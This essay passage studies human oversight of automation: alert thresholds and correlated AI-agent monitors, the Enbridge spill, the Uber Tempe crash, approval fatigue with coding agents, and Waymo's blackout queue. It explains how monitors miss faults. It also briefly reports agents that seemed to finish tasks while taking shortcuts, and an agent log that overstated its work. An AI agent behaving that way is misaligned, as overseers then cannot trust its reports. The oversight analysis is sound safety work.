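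With a threshold of 0.5%, a supervisor who follows the rule perfectly may stop the system 199 times needlessly before catching one real fault. Many organisations would find that hard to tolerate, and the supervisor may look incompetent. But if the losses from a needless stop and a missed fault have been estimated correctly, this policy still has the lowest expected loss.

The rule does not imply that Enbridge should have shut down a pipeline for every leak alarm. In 2010 the control room called its analysts an average of 1.6 to 4.2 times per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 times a year. Suppose that one of the alarms behind those calls came from a rupture each year, an invented figure that is probably too high. The chance that a typical alarm was real would then be below 0.1%.

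By 6:35 a.m. on July 26, the staff had much more evidence of a leak than a typical alarm provides. They had pumped for an hour without raising the pressure, and most of the oil had not arrived. Keeping the line off while somebody walked along the pipe would have been fairly cheap. If the wait would have cost $1 million and a restart into a broken pipe would have added $400 million to the damage, about half of what the clean-up had cost by mid-2012, the staff should have waited unless they put the chance of a leak at one in 400 or less. The operator had already named a leak as one of only two possibilities, which suggests a much higher chance than that.

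### Why a second alert matters so much

Faults in AI agents may be much rarer than one alarm in 20. A fault might occur in one of every 20,000 runs, close to the one in 23,500 that Anthropic found in its first scan of old cyber tests. A monitor that catches 90% of faulty runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones would be good by most standards.

Among two million runs, 100 are faulty and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 1,999,900 normal runs, or 19,999. The probability that an alert is real is therefore

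90 / (90 + 19,999) = 0.45%.

If M is 200 times F, the threshold is 0.5%. A single alert falls just below it, so the supervisor should let the run continue.

Now suppose a second monitor of the same quality checks every run independently. It alerts on 81 of the 90 faulty runs that the first one caught, but on only about 200 of the 19,999 false alarms. If both monitors alert, the probability of a real fault is

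81 / (81 + 200) = 29%.

This is nearly 60 times the threshold, and the supervisor should stop the run at once.

If each monitor reports to a different team, both teams can follow the rule and still get the wrong result. Each sees one alert, works out that it has a 0.45% chance of being real, and carries on. Only someone who sees both alerts can know that the chance is 29%. The next table gives the expected cost of four policies over 20,000 runs, with one fault on average.

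| Policy | Needless stops | Faults missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 1 | 200F |
| Stop when the first monitor alerts | 200 | 0.10 | 220F |
| Stop when either monitor alerts | 398 | 0.01 | 400F |
| Stop only when both alert | 2 | 0.19 | 40F |

Two teams that keep their alerts to themselves end up in the first row, because neither ever has enough evidence to stop. If they share their alerts, they can reach the last row and cut the expected cost by four-fifths without improving either monitor. (The second row is worse than doing nothing, because each alert is slightly too weak to justify a stop.)

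So the threshold for telling someone about an alert should be much lower than the threshold for acting on it. At 20,000 runs a day, each team would pass on about 200 alerts, far too many to read carefully. But software can match the two teams' alerts, and only about three runs a day would have alerts from both.

The evidence at Marshall was scattered in much the same way.

| Evidence of a leak | Who had it | Who did not |
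|---|---|---|
| Leak alarm during the shutdown | Evening operators, shift leads and analyst | Night operator and at least one night shift lead |
| Little of the pumped oil arriving | Night staff and terminal operator | Emergency dispatchers |
| Eight calls about a strong smell | Emergency dispatchers | Everyone at Enbridge |

The regional manager treated the lack of phone calls as evidence that there was no leak. He could have learned otherwise from the emergency dispatchers, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone in the control room tried to get information from people near Marshall.

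### When two alerts count as one

The chance of a real fault rises from 0.45% to 29% only if the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's. Two monitors that read the same data, or react to the same harmless quirk, will often raise false alarms together. If the second monitor repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, instead of the 1% expected by chance, two alerts mean only a 3.9% chance of a real fault. If it repeats half of them, the chance is 0.8%, and if it copies the first monitor exactly, the chance stays at 0.45%.

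In a hacking test, legitimate attacks can trip several monitors at once, so even two alerts like OpenAI's of June 27, 2026 might have been weak evidence. Two monitors can also miss the same problem if both rely on an agent's written reasoning and that reasoning contains a false statement.

Enbridge staff received dozens of signals, but most were not independent, so staff could have learned little by counting them. The repeated leak alarms all came from one program. That program had a known fault during the first restart because it was still using the wrong pressures for a pumping station that Enbridge had closed for an inspection. Column separation could also explain the low pressure and the missing oil, at least for a while.

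They needed evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. Pumping fills a gap but not a broken pipe, so pressure that stayed near zero long after the gap should have closed was strong evidence of a leak. Someone at the pipe could have provided even better evidence.

Second opinions can lack independence too. By the morning, two analysts, several shift leads and a supervisor had accepted column separation as the explanation, but the shift leads and the supervisor had mostly deferred to the analysts. The NTSB concludes that the night analyst had in practice become the team's leader, although his job was only to interpret alarms. His instructions were to tell the shift lead that the software was unreliable and that the decision to start the line was the operator's. The analyst thought the operator should check the pressures for a leak, but the operator relied on the analyst.

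### What EU law requires of supervisors

Laws on AI oversight could in principle prescribe a threshold. The most prominent one, the European Union's AI Act, does not. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
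- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These duties cover most of the steps between detecting a deviation and stopping the system, but the article does not specify how large an anomaly must be, how likely a fault must be, or how long a supervisor may take to decide. It requires only that oversight be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Enbridge's control room could arguably have met an equivalent standard, since its operators had monitors, training and the power to stop the pipeline.

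The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people must separately verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems before anyone may act on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. This is human-in-the-loop oversight. Separate verification matters because, as explained above, a second person who knows the first one's answer provides a much weaker check.

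Article 14 is also meant to address risks that remain after other safeguards are applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the areas those safeguards cover, including risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider could set a numerical threshold as part of its risk management, and future technical standards could recommend one.

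None of this applies yet. The oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for these systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

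Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a company could keep running an older system with no Article 14 duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### Context or a number fixed in advance

The cost rule is a good argument for leaving thresholds to context. F and M vary enormously between systems, and so does the right threshold, so no single number set in law could suit them all. If a mistaken stop does as much harm as a missed fault, as it might for a tool that drafts invitations, a supervisor should wait to intervene until a fault is more likely than not. If an agent can delete patient records, even a 1% chance of a fault may be enough reason to stop it.

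Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes that the strength of monitoring should depend on how serious an agent's failures could be, whether people can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. The paper, written by people from companies, universities and civil society, also warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who run it or miss critical failures.

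Enbridge's draft procedure was also a sensible adjustment to context. A deliberately drained pipeline may need more than ten minutes to refill, and one operator had used the procedure to start such a line earlier in 2010. Staff will soon lose respect for a rule that forces them to halt every legitimate start of this kind.

But context also makes it easier for people to believe what they already expect. The Enbridge staff wanted to deliver oil on schedule and had an explanation for the alarms that had nearly always been right. They chose how much time to allow while the pumps were running and the alarms were sounding. Someone who sets a threshold beforehand does not yet know which answer will be convenient, and can also consider harm to outsiders, such as the people living along the Kalamazoo River.

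The law should probably leave the number open but require each operator of a high-risk system to write one down, with the estimates of F and M behind it, before the system starts. Regulators could then question the estimates, and investigators could establish whether anyone had exceeded the limit. Article 14 does not clearly require such a record.

Enbridge had several written numerical thresholds, but these were not enough. An operator also needs to decide in advance what evidence can cancel an alarm and who may accept it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is stricter than Enbridge's because it requires conclusive evidence that a severe alert is false, but staff still decide what counts as conclusive. A pipeline rule could have allowed pumping to continue only after a normal pressure reading beyond the suspected gap or a report from someone who had walked the line.

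Exceptions can work the same way if people approve them beforehand. If the shift lead had estimated the filling time before the first restart and kept to that estimate, the line would have stopped at about 4:34 a.m. instead of 5:03. At the rate the operator reported, the earlier stop would have kept roughly 190,000 gallons out of the broken pipe.

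## The safety driver in the Uber test-car crash of 2018

The safety driver of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had far less warning than Enbridge's staff, who had 17 hours and dozens of alarms to recognise a leak. The driver's only alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the car hit a woman crossing the road.

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across several lanes, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018. She died at the scene. The system did all the steering and braking on a mapped route, and Uber employed the driver to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from a camera pointed at the driver.

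### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed to be standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed to be standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to drive along the next lane | Looking down |
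| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed to be standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to ride along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle directly ahead; recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
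| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

The driver first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It then defaulted to predicting that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It was not designed to predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be crossing.

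Uber had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of gravitational acceleration, the system waited one second because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real, and the driver was supposed to take over, but no alert sounded when the second began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

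The one-second wait probably made less difference than it seems. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could rise, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Most of the available time had already passed while the software was reclassifying her.

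### How much time a driver needed

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, according to the NTSB. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Streetlights lit her path and nothing blocked the view. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving slowly towards the spot saw a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, although the officer driving knew where to look.

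The trip also shows how fast this driver could take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had control three seconds later. According to the NTSB's figures, braking had to begin about two seconds before impact. To give her three seconds to take over, an alert would have had to sound five seconds before impact, when the software classified Herzberg as a stationary object outside the car's path. People may react faster in an emergency than in a routine handover, but an alert 0.2 seconds before impact was useless, and one at 1.2 seconds would probably also have been too late.

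### The person and the design

The driver streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradict this. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

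Uber had good reason to expect this kind of failure. It banned phones, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers using them. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Managers rarely watched the in-car camera footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this driver's footage. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had won a performance award a few months before the crash. As Baum and Laux's argument implies, a record with no reported problems was weak evidence that she had been watching.

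Uber had also removed two backups. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person who logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and had the driver do the logging as well, which allowed the company to run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

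Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its own equipment switched on, slightly varying the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. Emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 runs and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, and it had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below this car's speed. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the same model also either stopped before hitting a dummy with a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

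Either an attentive driver or the factory equipment would probably have saved Herzberg, so her death depended on both failures. The design failure was more dangerous because it affected every car in the fleet. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe. If all of them were out and each driver looked away 1% of the time (an invented figure), there would be a one-in-three chance at any given moment that at least one car had nobody watching. Uber's training prepared drivers for people crossing outside crosswalks, so the company knew its software handled this hazard badly and had left it to the drivers.

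### How attention declines over a watch

A driver without a phone would also have found the job difficult. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved like a clock hand and reporting its occasional double jumps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of such experiments. In many later studies, accuracy stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes.

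Supervisors can also become slower to detect signals without missing more of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested 52 people for two hours on a simulated radar display for a highly automated air traffic control system. Ten signals appeared in each half hour, and people took significantly longer to detect them as the session went on, so the human part of the detection delay described earlier grew.

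Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at monitoring over time. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research. In some experiments, people became less able to distinguish signals from noise, while in many others they only demanded more evidence before responding. People may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two effects.

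Herzberg died 39 minutes into the trip on public roads, when most of the usual decline in accuracy would already have happened. But a 10% drop is far too small to explain why the driver looked at her phone for a third of the journey. Mackworth's result does suggest that even a conscientious driver would sometimes have missed a pedestrian.

### Complacency when automation rarely fails

Complacency comes closer to explaining the driver's phone use. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Their volunteers monitored an automated system for failures while doing other tasks by hand. They noticed fewer failures when the automation was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

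In a follow-up experiment, the automation worked 87.5% of the time throughout for six people, while its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for six others. Everyone did four half-hour sessions over two days, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People monitored poorly when the reliability had been constant but not when it had varied. Moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not help, so where people were looking did not fully explain the poor monitoring.

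Automation that fails one time in eight is much worse than anything a company would put on a public road. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer, so improving a system can make its supervisor worse at noticing when it fails.

The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues limits this conclusion, because people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Uber had given its drivers a second task, and this driver had added a third. Yet Mackworth's volunteers got worse at monitoring even though they had nothing else to do. Failures may have been frequent enough in the 1993 experiment to keep people engaged. If so, a dedicated supervisor would help less where failures are rare.

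The driver's phone use also went beyond anything these experiments tested. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of complacency, but she had deliberately put the phone in place before leaving the garage, though months of uneventful trips probably made that feel safe.

### Losing the practice that intervention requires

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" addresses skill as well as attention. Operators keep a skill by using it, but automation takes over the routine work in which they would have practised. It also leaves them with a weaker grasp of what the system is doing at any moment. They then have to step in when it fails, which is likely to be when the task is hardest.

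Bainbridge thought operators would lose both skill and awareness of the situation. The safety driver in the Tempe crash lacked awareness. Lost skill explains little about the crash, because the NTSB ruled out inexperience and the driver had taken over promptly when the system asked her to.

The argument may apply more strongly to AI agents. A safety driver can keep in practice by driving to work, but a programmer who delegates all the coding no longer does the work they have to judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself, because developers train models on human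 feedback.

Much of the evidence behind this position paper is early or indirect. For example, it cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, but that finding is little help in judging whether they could supervise an agent. It is plausible that supervisors lose skill, but establishing this would require a study that follows the same supervisors over months.

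### Approval fatigue in people who use coding agents

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of approval fatigue, which Anthropic has seen among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users who click "approve" all day stop reading closely. Some users switched off the prompts.

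Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* from Anthropic. That figure does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests, and a user who never read them would approve 100%. The useful number would be the share of harmful requests that users approve.

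Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default on several plans. Claude works for longer in this mode without interrupting the user, so the change moves many users from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The manual reviewers may already have been approving by habit, so the result partly reflects how weak their approval had become.

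### Other studies of people who supervise agents

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of every step.

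| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

According to the log in the pizza case, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant read this and believed it, but the basket held only two. Other participants complained that the logs were long and repetitive, which made it hard to catch up after looking away.

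The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are rough with only 12 people, but participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. This suggests that a clear account of an agent's work can reassure people without helping them check it.

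Passi and Singh found similar examples in a computational biology laboratory. Their report for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, follows a team that gives coding agents ordinary laboratory tasks and then examines the results. A closer look showed that some agents that appeared to have finished a task had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that users can only intervene meaningfully if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. They also think very reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones. This matches the complacency experiments, but Passi and Singh did not measure it, and the team they followed was looking for errors, unlike most users of agents.

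Supervising an agent is in some ways easier than supervising a car. A user can often pause an agent without any special skill, and usually has longer than four seconds to do it. But a driver who looks up sees the whole situation almost at once, whereas a user who returns to an agent may have to read through an hour of work. Users also spend longer at the task than the participants in any of these experiments did. Anthropic found in a study of about 400,000 sessions that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Many of them do something else while it runs, as Parasuraman's volunteers were doing when they missed failures.

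### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users, the opposite of what we would expect if agents simply made people complacent. According to figures reported by Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and interrupted it in about 5% of turns. People who had completed around 750 sessions let it run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, but interrupted it in about 9% of turns.

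This is evidence against the simplest version of complacency, in which people hand over control and stop watching. Experienced users seem to have changed how they oversee the system. With the prompts turned off, they can't refuse a bad action in advance, so they have to interrupt it.

It is weaker evidence that experienced users supervise well. A turn without approvals may contain more actions, so the rate per action could fall while the rate per turn rises. If a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains ten, the rates are 1 and 0.9 interruptions per 100 actions. The Decoder concludes from the same study that experienced users do not intervene much more often. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop sooner. Anthropic points out, in a passage that The Greek Courier reproduces, that manual approval was the default setting, so part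 of the shift may just be people adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

None of these figures include the failures that people miss, which are where complacency shows up. The Uber driver would have looked attentive by a similar measure, since she took over when the car prompted her to and logged the event on the tablet, but she missed the one emergency that came without a useful warning.

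### Breaks, cameras and planted faults

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and the slowing of reactions. Urging people to concentrate had no effect, which suggests that products that merely remind users to check the output may not keep them attentive.

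Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents. After the crash, Uber limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a break after two, but most of the decline in vigilance happens within 35 minutes. Rotating the supervisors of agents also takes time, because each new supervisor must first work out what the agent has already done. Rotation would not have prevented the Tempe crash, since the driver was already looking at her phone when she set off.

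A camera that tracks where drivers look would have been more useful there. After the crash, Uber installed one that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. If it had chimed after three seconds, it would have sounded about half a dozen times in the last three minutes of the trip. The final chime would have come about three seconds before the impact, leaving the driver roughly one second to look up and brake. The earlier reports would probably have mattered more, because a supervisor could have told her to stop driving. The NTSB calls the camera and the return of a second person to each car a beginning. There was little experience to judge either by when the NTSB published its report, as Uber was then testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

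A camera can show that somebody is facing the road or the screen, but not that they would notice a problem. An organisation can test this directly by planting harmless faults, without telling the supervisor when they will come, and counting how many the supervisor catches. The evidence that planting faults also improves attention is indirect but fairly good. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals, and detect them faster, when signals are more frequent, and that people who trained with frequent signals do better even when signals later become rare. Telling supervisors their results would add feedback, which also helped Mackworth's volunteers.

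However, a company learns very little about a supervisor's reliability from a few planted faults. A supervisor who catches only 86% of faults would still catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time. The faults must also resemble real ones, or supervisors will learn to spot the tests. Realistic tests are easier to run with agents than with cars. A company can insert a forged request to delete a database and block it if the supervisor lets it through, but it cannot safely send a pedestrian into the road at night to test a driver.

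## Waymo's remote staff in the San Francisco power cut of 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis send requests to remote staff when they need guidance. Nobody watches the road from inside the car or from afar, whereas Uber's safety driver had to notice danger herself and her attention had lapsed. Waymo's arrangement therefore depends less on watchfulness than on having enough staff free to answer. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many cars requested confirmation at about the same time, and some stood at junctions until an answer came.

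### What the remote staff can do

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote staff respond to specific requests and do not monitor any car continuously. A typical exchange takes seconds. The car sends a question, such as whether a passenger has left a mess or how to get around an obstacle. Someone who is free looks at the scene, replies, and is then available to help another car. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that the car's software can reject the advice and resolves most questions before anyone answers.

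The staff cannot steer or brake, with one partial exception: a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Nobody had used it outside training by the time of the letter. But the staff's advice can still affect what a car does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information.

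When a car will not cross a junction until a remote worker confirms that it may, oversight is briefly human-in-the-loop. In Baum and Laux's terms, the worker is a gate, so the process halts when no worker is free to respond.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time and about 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. The numbers may have been different on the night of the power cut. Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret, and all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose theirs.

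### The evening of December 20

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis, some traffic lights had failed by noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, sometimes after requesting confirmation from remote staff, and they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

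Nine minutes before that, the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit (2026), a trade magazine, reports that his texts continued for three hours, so suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and cars returning to a depot probably had to cross more dark junctions.

City officials say the trouble began earlier. The head of the emergency management department told a hearing in March that it began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. An article on Lightsource puts the start of the blackout at 2:30 p.m. and the first public complaint about a stalled Waymo moments later. Both accounts could be right, since one car could have stalled before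 the surge. But the first complaint came almost three and a half hours before Waymo suspended the service.

The accounts also differ on how much harm the cars did. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quoted a Waymo representative who told the regulator that cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least three. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's phrase is consistent with that count but gives little idea of how serious the cases were.

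SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, as does KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The true number of cars was lower. Waymo's filing, which disclosed figures the company had at first withheld, lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer by the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two.

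The cars' driving software mostly worked during the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars.

### How a queue forms

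Because Waymo keeps its request rates secret, the rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is 25 hours of work every hour, so on average 25 of the 70 staff are busy and cars hardly wait.

If each car sends four requests an hour, 12,000 requests arrive every hour, and answering them takes 100 staff. Seventy staff can answer only 8,400, so the queue grows by 3,600 an hour. A request sent at the end of the first hour would wait about 26 minutes.

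This assumes that cars keep sending requests while they wait. A car stuck at one junction does not reach the next, so a real queue would level off. If cars send four requests per hour of driving, the queue stops growing when 2,100 cars are moving, because they produce exactly the 8,400 requests an hour that the staff can answer. The other 900 cars, three in ten, are standing still, for a little over six minutes per request.

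The average workload does not show this. If the surge lasts three hours and the cars send one request an hour for the rest of the day, the daily average is about 1.4 requests per car per hour. That would keep 34 people busy, so a manager who looked only at the average would conclude that 70 people were about twice as many as Waymo needed.

Staffing for average demand works well when cars run into difficulty independently. If each car sends an average of one request an hour, 3,000 cars send about 50 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about 7, and 70 staff can answer 140 a minute. Chance alone would practically never produce 140 requests in a minute. But a power cut can make many cars need help at once. If all 829 cars in the affected area had sent a request in the same minute, the staff would have needed about six minutes to answer them, even with no requests from other cities.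 Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected trips, which can predict regular peaks such as Friday evenings but not a sudden surge caused by a substation fire.

A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 people could have handled them in 50 minutes. The requests must have come close together, taken longer to answer, or reached fewer people. Waymo assigns each request only to someone certified for that type, so some of the 70 may not have been eligible.

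Smith also suggests, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage alone would cause, though he labels this as speculation. He points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that is stuck behind another stalled car.

About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, and at the hearing one city supervisor objected to relying on them. Distance was probably not the problem that night. Waymo reports a median one-way transmission delay of 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 milliseconds from American centres, and the extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with a two-minute stop.

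### When stopping does harm

Pausing until somebody answers is usually the cautious choice, but under the cost rule from the Enbridge case, the right threshold for pausing depends on how much harm a needless stop does. One car stopped at a quiet junction may delay a passenger by a minute. The harm rises steeply when many cars stop at once, because they can close a road to ambulances. A threshold that is right for each car separately can therefore be far too low for the fleet. Smith makes a related criticism, that companies may be treating each vehicle as independent when they need to manage them as a system.

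Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Smith wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. He says that if a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than cars that need no human fallback.

Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the remote staff. On December 20 they were apparently still in contact but waiting for answers, and according to the filing they are designed to wait. A time limit on waiting would cover both situations. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds for whatever reason. Markey's office objects that such plans assume the vehicle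 can pull over without help, and a car boxed in at a junction may not be able to.

It is better to reduce the load before cars get stuck. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. In the example with four requests an hour, 70 staff can support only 2,100 moving cars whatever the company does. If it parks slightly more than 900 cars in advance, it can offer nearly the same service without leaving hundreds standing in the road.

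### What Waymo changed

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Since July 1, 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

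Cutting the number of requests is probably the most useful change. In the example, halving the rate from four an hour to two would reduce the staff needed from 100 to 50, while handling the original rate would take 30 more trained people at a moment's notice. But marking blackouts doesn't help when something else strands the cars. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display on July 4, 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes traffic jams on November 18 around cars that could not get through flooded streets.

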